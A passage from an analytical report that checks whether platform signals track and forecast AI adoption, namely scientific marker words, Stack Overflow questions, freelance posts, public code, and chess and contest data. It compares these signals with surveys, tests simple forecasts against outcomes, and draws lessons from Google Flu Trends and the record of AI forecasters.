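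For scientific writing, the estimate from text is close to the survey figure. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate from marker words that 77% of full papers in 2025 involved LLMs, and they cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of researchers were using LLMs for writing help in the middle of that year. However, the first figure is a share of papers and the second a share of people. If 70% of researchers use an LLM whenever they write, a paper with one active writer has a 70% chance of involving an LLM, and a paper with two has a 91% chance ($1 - 0.3^2$). Any estimate between 70% and 91% would therefore be consistent with the survey, as would a lower one if researchers use LLMs on only some of their papers. The lower bound of 13.5% for 2024 abstracts, though, would have looked badly wrong if read as a share of authors.

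In public code, the signal and the survey agree in direction. The classifier attributed about 29% of US Python functions to AI around the end of 2024. In the Developer Survey, 62% of respondents used AI in 2024 and 79% in 2025, so the share was perhaps 70% around the end of 2024. If users and non-users wrote equally many functions, AI wrote about 41% of the functions that users published. The same team estimated that output rose by 3.6% on average. If that rise came entirely from the 70% of developers who used AI, their output rose by about 5%, far below the 40% that another team found for autocomplete tools.

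For coding agents, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of AI agents at work rose from 14% of respondents in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. Signed agent commits on GitHub also rose steeply, to more than 320,000 a month by April 2026. Developers can switch the signatures off, so the two measures agree only on the direction of the change, not its size.

Stack Overflow's questions moved the right way, but by too much. Suppose that a share $u$ of the people who used to ask questions now use AI, and that they have stopped asking a fraction $d$ of their questions. If everyone asked equally often before and the non-users carry on as usual, the fall is

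$$F = u \cdot d \le u$$

In 2025, $u$ was about 79%, so AI users could account for a fall of at most 79% even if they all stopped asking questions. Questions actually fell 87% to 90% below the earlier trend. Either frequent askers took up AI faster than the average respondent, or people who don't use AI left as well, perhaps because fewer members remained to answer them. The question count therefore now overstates the share of programmers who use AI.

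By the end of April 2023, posts were about 25% below the comparison sites, and 44% of that year's survey respondents used AI tools. Together these figures imply that users cut back by more than half on average ($0.25/0.44 = 57\%$). That is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which ChatGPT users were only slightly less likely than non-users to contribute weekly, unless the people who cut back most had left the site and missed the survey.

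Reading on Stack Overflow held up better than asking questions there. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 50% of respondents used both AI and Stack Overflow, and only 1% used AI alone. Stack Overflow also reports that 16% of respondents to its main 2026 survey said they now visit more often to check the sources of AI answers.

Freelance job posts imply more AI use than the firm surveys do. Posts in kinds of work exposed to AI fell by about a fifth by the summer of 2023, but the Census Bureau's figure for firms using AI was still only about 6% in September 2024, calculated from Allen's report that it rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, over the next year. Both can be right only if the few firms that used AI bought a large share of freelance work, which is possible because companies that hire online are not typical firms. The old Census question was also narrow, and a bakery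 that used ChatGPT to write its newsletter might reasonably have answered no.

Like the freelance data, the household survey suggests that some people use AI instead of hiring. About 12 million people, or 4.5% of adults, reported doing this, according to USAFacts. Most households never hired freelancers, and nobody has asked Upwork's clients the same question, so how often those clients make this substitution remains unchecked.

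Signals from contest sites mostly conflict with what contestants report. In the unofficial Advent of Code survey, up to 38% of respondents may have used AI in 2024, far more than the leaderboard showed. Even that upper bound is well below the 62% of Stack Overflow respondents who used AI tools that year. Some programmers who use AI at work evidently don't use it for puzzles they solve for fun, so even a perfect survey of general AI use would not be enough to calibrate a contest signal.

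On Codeforces, 43% of surveyed contestants used LLMs at least occasionally when practicing, which the rules allow, while the rate of severe sanctions stayed flat at 3% or less. None of these surveys covers use during rounds, and chess has no comparable survey.

### The seven cases side by side

The rows run from the best-supported inference to the weakest, judged on the years the evidence covers. The last column shows whether each signal still works.

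| Case | Quantity tracked | Best comparison group | Main rival explanation | Did the instrument change? | Does it still work in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Share of papers containing LLM-style words | The same archive before 2023 | People imitate LLM style without using one | Yes, models and authors drop known marker words | Yes, if researchers keep checking the word list |
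| Stack Overflow | Questions people no longer ask | Programming languages that ChatGPT handled less well | Strict moderation, and members leaving because others left | Yes, later deletions change old counts | No, few questions remain and no group is unaffected |
| Freelance markets | Jobs clients no longer post | Less exposed kinds of work on the same site | Interest rates, and budgets moving between kinds of work | Possibly, through fees and rules | Partly, for shares of posts by kind of work |
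| Public code | Share of functions AI wrote, and signed agent commits | Code from before AI tools, and the same developers over time | Developers adopt AI when they are about to write more | Yes, editors change default signatures | Partly, for traces in new projects |
| Chess | Match with engine moves, draws and closed accounts | Soviet players without chess computers, before 1989 | Legal study, and ratings frozen during Covid | Yes, new engines and better detection | Barely, since almost every serious player studies with an engine |
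| Codeforces | Timing of submissions and rate of sanctions | Other problems in the same round | Copying between contestants, and misjudged difficulty | Yes, new rules and new enforcement | Only for individual anomalies |
| Advent of Code | Fastest and hundredth-place times | Hard puzzles against easy ones | More racers and more practice | Yes, the leaderboard ended | No |

### Which designs hold up

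In the data for the four cases at the top, exposure to AI varies by degree, which makes the results harder to attribute to other causes than a drop in a total. Stack Overflow generally lost more posts in languages with more code on GitHub, and freelance posts fell most for the kinds of work that people were searching for alongside "ChatGPT". Researchers call this a dose-response pattern, meaning that the effect grows with exposure.

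Placebo periods guard against a different mistake, which is attributing an existing trend to ChatGPT. In the ten years before ChatGPT, no change in scientific vocabulary came close to the 2024 jump in size or kind, so ordinary drift is an unlikely explanation. On Reddit's curiosity boards, the trend before ChatGPT accounted for the whole fall. Placebo periods can't rule out the effects of other events around the time of ChatGPT's release, such as layoffs at technology companies, so the two checks work best together.

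A single raw series has neither protection. Stack Overflow ranks second because of its comparisons between languages, sites and topics in 2023. Its 99% fall since then is far larger but much less informative, as the arithmetic with $u$ and $d$ illustrates. The draw rate in chess, the sanction rate on Codeforces and the hundredth-place time in Advent of Code have the same weakness, and the last two stayed flat while AI use was growing.

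Chess is the hardest case to rank. The comparison across the Iron Curtain is as good as anything in the top half of the table, but it concerns 1980s computers and shows how much access improved play rather than how many people had access. The two contest sites have the most certain evidence that someone used AI, but they rank lowest because that evidence is almost no help in estimating how many people did.

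Even the better designs depend on sorting work correctly into more and less exposed groups, and surveys show that this sorting can be wrong. Bick and colleagues compared actual use with common exposure scores, which rate how well AI could do a job's tasks. Some scores explain about half of the variation in use between occupations, but predictions for individual occupations can be far off. For example, 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, against a predicted 61%, while 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about double the prediction.

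Putting markets in the wrong group makes the estimated effect of AI too small. Suppose AI cuts posts by 30% in markets where clients really use it and by nothing elsewhere, and that a fifth of each group belongs in the other. Posts fall by 24% in the "exposed" group and by 6% in the "comparison" group. Difference-in-differences gives $1 - 0.76/0.94$, or 19%, instead of 30%. Liu and colleagues sorted freelance markets by an exposure score, so their estimate of about 20% may be too low. Researchers could now sort by measured use instead, but the task-level survey data begin only in August 2025, after AI had reached most of the comparison markets.

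### When the yardstick is unreliable

A serious objection to this comparison is that the surveys may be unreliable. If one poll finds that 65% of adults use an LLM every week and another finds that half have never used a chatbot, then agreement with a survey proves little, and disagreement may come from errors in the survey. People also hide their AI use, as the survey of university students suggested.

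The objection holds for levels of use but is weaker for change. A survey with a constant error can still measure growth, because the error affects both the first and last measurements. Rainie and Anderson found that weekly LLM use rose by 13 points between early 2025 and May 2026. In the series by Bick and colleagues, which covers only adults under 65, any use rose by 13.8 points between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The two surveys asked different questions and found different levels of use, but almost the same growth. This reasoning doesn't hold when a survey changes its wording, as the Census Bureau's did in 2025 and Stack Overflow's did in 2026.

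Surveys and platform statistics also tend to go wrong for different reasons. Embarrassment can make researchers deny using an LLM, but it doesn't add marker words such as "underscore" to their papers. Authors who imitate LLM style can inflate the marker-word estimate without affecting the answers to Wiley's survey. When the two measures give similar results, a shared error is therefore an unlikely explanation. Stack Overflow's survey is a partial exception because it recruits from the site whose decline it would be checking, so people who left are missing from both the survey and the site's statistics.

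The objection mostly holds for firms. Credible estimates of adoption in late 2025 range from 18% to 78%, depending on the survey's respondents and weighting, and almost any trend in freelance posts would fit within that range.

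## What the signals can forecast

A forecaster might use a platform statistic for three tasks. The first is nowcasting, which means estimating how many people use AI now, before the next survey comes out. The second is predicting the statistic itself, such as the number of questions Stack Overflow will receive next month. The third and most ambitious is predicting future AI use or its effects on the economy. Success at one task doesn't imply success at the others, because a statistic can be easy to predict and still have little connection to how many people use AI.

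### Continuing the fall in Stack Overflow's questions

Stack Overflow's question count allows a simple test of predicting the statistic itself. In the counts that KIberblick published, new questions fell from 17,915 in December 2024 to 4,166 in December 2025, or about 11.4% a month. If the count had kept falling at that rate, September 2026 would have had

$$4166 \times \left(\frac{4166}{17915}\right)^{9/12} \approx 1395$$

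questions. The actual count was 969, which is 31% lower.

| Month in 2026 | Forecast | Count |
|---|---|---|
| June | 2,009 | 1,705 |
| July | 1,779 | 1,175 |
| August | 1,575 | 1,019 |
| September | 1,395 | 969 |
| October | 1,235 | About 1,000, projected from 808 by the 24th |

The forecast would not have reached 969 until December 2026, so the actual decline was three months ahead. Cruder methods did much worse. Assuming no change gives 4,166, and a straight line through the two December counts drops below zero in April 2026. But the count has barely moved since August, and the constant rate of decline would take it to about 225 by December 2027. If questions settle near 1,000 a month instead, that forecast will be too low by a factor of about four.

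The forecast also depends on when somebody ran the query. PPC Land's August query returned 17,938 questions for December 2024 and 3,314 for December 2025. With those counts, the same formula forecasts 934 questions for September, within 4% of the actual count. Because the formula is the same, the difference between a good forecast and a poor one comes entirely from revisions or errors in the data.

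Even a perfect forecast of this count would add almost nothing to what we know about AI adoption. The count was 109,120 in November 2022. A count of 1,395 is 98.7% below that, and a count of 969 is 99.1% below. From 969, the decline can grow by less than one percentage point, whatever happens to AI use.

Even when measured as a percentage, the decline in questions doesn't track growth in AI use. Questions fell by 77% in the year to December 2025 and by another 77% in the next nine months. Over roughly the same two periods, the share of developers using AI in Stack Overflow's survey rose by 17 points and then by 4. Small events also affect the count more now that so few questions are posted. If one programming course told 100 students to post a question each, the September count would rise by 10%.

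### An S-shaped curve for developers

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The usual model of this S-shape is the logistic curve,

$$p_t = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

where $p_t$ is the share of people using the technology in year $t$, $K$ is the ceiling, $a$ sets the starting point and $b$ sets the speed. If the ceiling is 100%, the odds of being a user (users divided by non-users) grow by the same factor every year.

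The share of Stack Overflow respondents using AI tools was 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. These shares correspond to odds of 0.79, 1.63 and 3.76, so the odds slightly more than doubled each year. The best-fitting curve multiplies the odds by about 2.2 a year and forecasts odds of 8.1, or a share of 89%, for 2026.

The published share was 83%, according to Ardan Labs, so the S-curve's forecast was 6 points too high. A straight line through the three earlier results would have given 97%, 14 points too high. The simplest forecast, repeating the 2025 figure of 79%, would have been closer than either, at 4 points too low.

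The 2026 survey's new wording probably raised the share. With the old wording, the result might have been below 83%, and the curve's miss larger. The respondents also changed, with the share who said they worked in an organization of one rising from 4% to 10%, according to Stack Overflow. It is unclear how much of that is a real change in how developers work.

A ceiling below 100% would explain the miss, since some developers may never use AI. Fitting the same three results with different ceilings gives the following forecasts:

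| Assumed ceiling | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 89% |
| 95% | 87% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 85% | 83% |

A ceiling of 85% gives exactly the right answer, but only someone who already knew the result would have picked it. The three earlier results can't identify a ceiling, because use had risen by 18 points and then by 17, with hardly any slowdown. The best-fitting ceiling is 114%, which is impossible.

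Other surveys from early 2026 would not have settled the matter. In a small survey that Stack Overflow ran in April, 21% of respondents used neither AI agents nor any other AI-assisted technology, which suggests that at most a little over 80% used AI. The same page lists that group at 14% in 2025, but the two versions of the question are probably not comparable, because the main survey shows non-users falling from 21% to 17%. JetBrains (2026) found that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work in January, one percentage point above the forecast of 89%.

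The share of developers who use AI also becomes less useful to forecast as it nears its ceiling. At 83%, it can grow by at most 17 points, and a change in the survey's wording could hide several of them. How developers use AI is changing much faster. According to Stack Overflow, the share using AI agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026. Among people who use coding assistants or agents, 73% now use them every day. Forecasts of agent use or hours of use would therefore be a better guide to the growth of AI use among programmers than forecasts of the share who use AI at all.

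### Which signals move first

Some signals will probably respond to a new AI tool sooner than others. One person with a fast program can set a record contest time, so records can change within days of somebody finding a way to use the tool. Displaced demand, such as missing forum questions or freelance jobs, should take longer to appear because many people have to change their habits. Changes in scientific vocabulary should appear last, because authors have to finish and publish their papers before anybody can count the words.

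The studies covered in earlier sections give these dates for the period after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022:

| Signal | First visible change | How often the data arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Winning times in Advent of Code | 3 and 4 December 2022 | Every December, until 2024 |
| Freelance posts in exposed markets | About 10% lower at the release | Continuously |
| Stack Overflow posts, against comparison sites | About eight weeks later | Continuously |
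| AI-style sentences in scientific papers | About five months later | Continuously, after a publication delay |

The dates fit the expected order but support it only weakly. They all come from one event, and the contest came first partly by luck, because Advent of Code began the day after ChatGPT's release. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in January, the contest could not have shown its effect for eleven months. The program that produced the fastest solve on 4 December also used an older model, GPT-3, so it doesn't show how quickly people took up the new one. The freelance figure covers only the exposed markets, not the comparison group, so it could include a drop in demand unrelated to AI.

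Earlier tools don't fit the pattern either. Similarweb dated the fall in Stack Overflow's visits to early 2022 and attributed it partly to GitHub Copilot. If that is right, AI was drawing visits away from the site months before any contest record was broken. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, but the fastest solve that December took 12 seconds, compared with 10 the year before.

A contest record is useful early evidence that a tool can do a task, but Advent of Code could provide that evidence only once a year, and its public leaderboard no longer exists. Stack Overflow's count fell later, but it reflected the behavior of thousands of people, and the drop came more than a year before the first quarterly survey of American adults asked about generative AI. The count was useful as a signal mainly because of this lead, and only while it still had room to fall.

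### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known attempt at nowcasting from online behavior. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the level of flu-like illness in the United States from how often people searched for related terms. Doctors already reported cases to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but those figures were delayed. If searches rose and fell with illness, Google could estimate that level sooner.

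*Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) recounts that Google's estimates put flu at about twice its true level in the 2012–13 season. They also failed to consistently beat a simple projection from two-week-old CDC data. Google ended the service in 2015. Many analyses blame the failure on a model that stayed largely the same while the world changed. Google had also begun suggesting related searches to its users, an instrument change that probably increased flu searches without any increase in flu.

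According to *Nowcasting economic and social data* (2014), search data can be accurate when people search independently, for instance because they feel ill, but become less reliable as more people search because others are doing it. Several AI signals have the same weakness. Some programmers leave Stack Overflow because other members have left, and some scientists may write "underscore" because they have read it so often.

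Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, point out that earlier critics had compared Google's estimates with final CDC figures, which officials don't have at the time because some doctors report late. Kandula and Shaman instead compared the estimates with the partial figures officials would have seen. Google's mean squared error was still about 2.5 times as large, even without the 2012–13 season, when its estimates were far off.

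They then corrected each week's Google estimate using the previous three weeks of CDC figures and Google estimates. This cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, making it smaller than the error in the partial CDC figures. Adding the corrected estimates also improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in every season they studied, but not in every region.

Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* used a model that continually updated the link between searches and illness. Adding the Google data cut the average error on weeks the model had not seen by 16.0% to 52.7%, compared with using past flu levels alone. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) presented a model that combined searches with past flu levels and outperformed every earlier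 model based on Google searches, including Google's own.

So search data were useful as a supplement to official flu figures, which could keep correcting them, but poor as a replacement. Platform statistics on AI use are harder to correct, because the CDC publishes flu figures every week, while the best population survey of AI use comes out every quarter and the Developer Survey every year. Three rounds of flu data take three weeks, but three rounds of the quarterly survey take nine months, and in that time authors can drop a marker word or a new model can stop producing it. Flu also returns every winter, so forecasters can keep improving their models, whereas a population takes up a technology for the first time only once.

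### How to test a signal

Four precautions would make it possible to tell whether a platform statistic can predict AI use.

1. Register the forecast in advance. For example, a researcher could publish a formula that turns the share of new GitHub projects with agent files into a forecast of daily agent use in the 2027 Developer Survey, before that survey opens. Otherwise it is too easy to find a ceiling of 85% afterward.

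2. Fix the definition of the outcome. The forecast should name the survey, the exact question and the group of respondents, and say what happens if the wording changes. Our World in Data had to redefine "professional developer" for 2026 because the survey stopped asking people whether they were developers by profession.

3. Archive the data on the day of the forecast. The Stack Overflow forecasts of 934 and 1,395 show how much a later revision can matter.

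4. Compare the result with simple extrapolation. A signal earns its place only if it predicts better than the last survey result or the recent trend.

A forecast that simply repeats the last survey result can be hard to beat. In the quarterly survey by Bick and colleagues, the share of American adults using generative AI had risen by about 2.5 points a quarter, to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Continuing that trend gives 64.3% for August 2026, but the survey found 60.8%. The trend missed by 3.5 points, while repeating the previous result missed by only 1. A 1-point miss is within the survey's sampling error, so a platform signal could hardly have done better that quarter.

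One successful forecast would prove little, because a worthless signal could beat simple extrapolation half the time by chance. Such a signal would beat it five times in a row only about 3% of the time, but five annual surveys take five years, longer than some of these signals have lasted. Researchers could run more tests by forecasting a single survey wave's results for many occupations or countries, although an error in that wave would affect all the tests.

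Existing tests meet only some of these conditions. The flu studies compared their models with simpler ones, but Kandula and Shaman worked years after the seasons they studied. Bilalić and colleagues registered their hypothesis about chess engines in advance, but it concerned moves that people had already played. The LEAP panel collects dated predictions about AI, made before the outcome, from experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). One question was about AI use, but the panel members answered from their own judgment, so it tests forecasters rather than a platform signal.

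### Forecasters' record on AI

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including LEAP's and his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
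| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasters underestimated what AI can do by much more than they underestimated its use. The outcome for work tasks was about 1.4 times the usual forecast, while the FrontierMath score was almost three times Todd's forecast, with three months left in the forecast period. So even a forecaster who knew the future benchmark scores would have had trouble predicting use. Economic effects are even further removed from capabilities than use is. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that they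 were right.

Todd attributes his early errors partly to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress seen after 2024 would last. He often picked a number halfway between the slower and faster trends, which proved too low when the faster trend continued. For the share of people using AI, following the recent trend has lately produced forecasts that were too high. The S-curve and the straight line both overshot the 2026 Developer Survey, and the trend in the quarterly survey overshot the August figure. Past underestimates of AI's abilities are therefore not a good reason to raise every forecast of adoption.

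Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several of his own were informal remarks that included numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, made the opposite error. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario's revenue forecast was still too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion.
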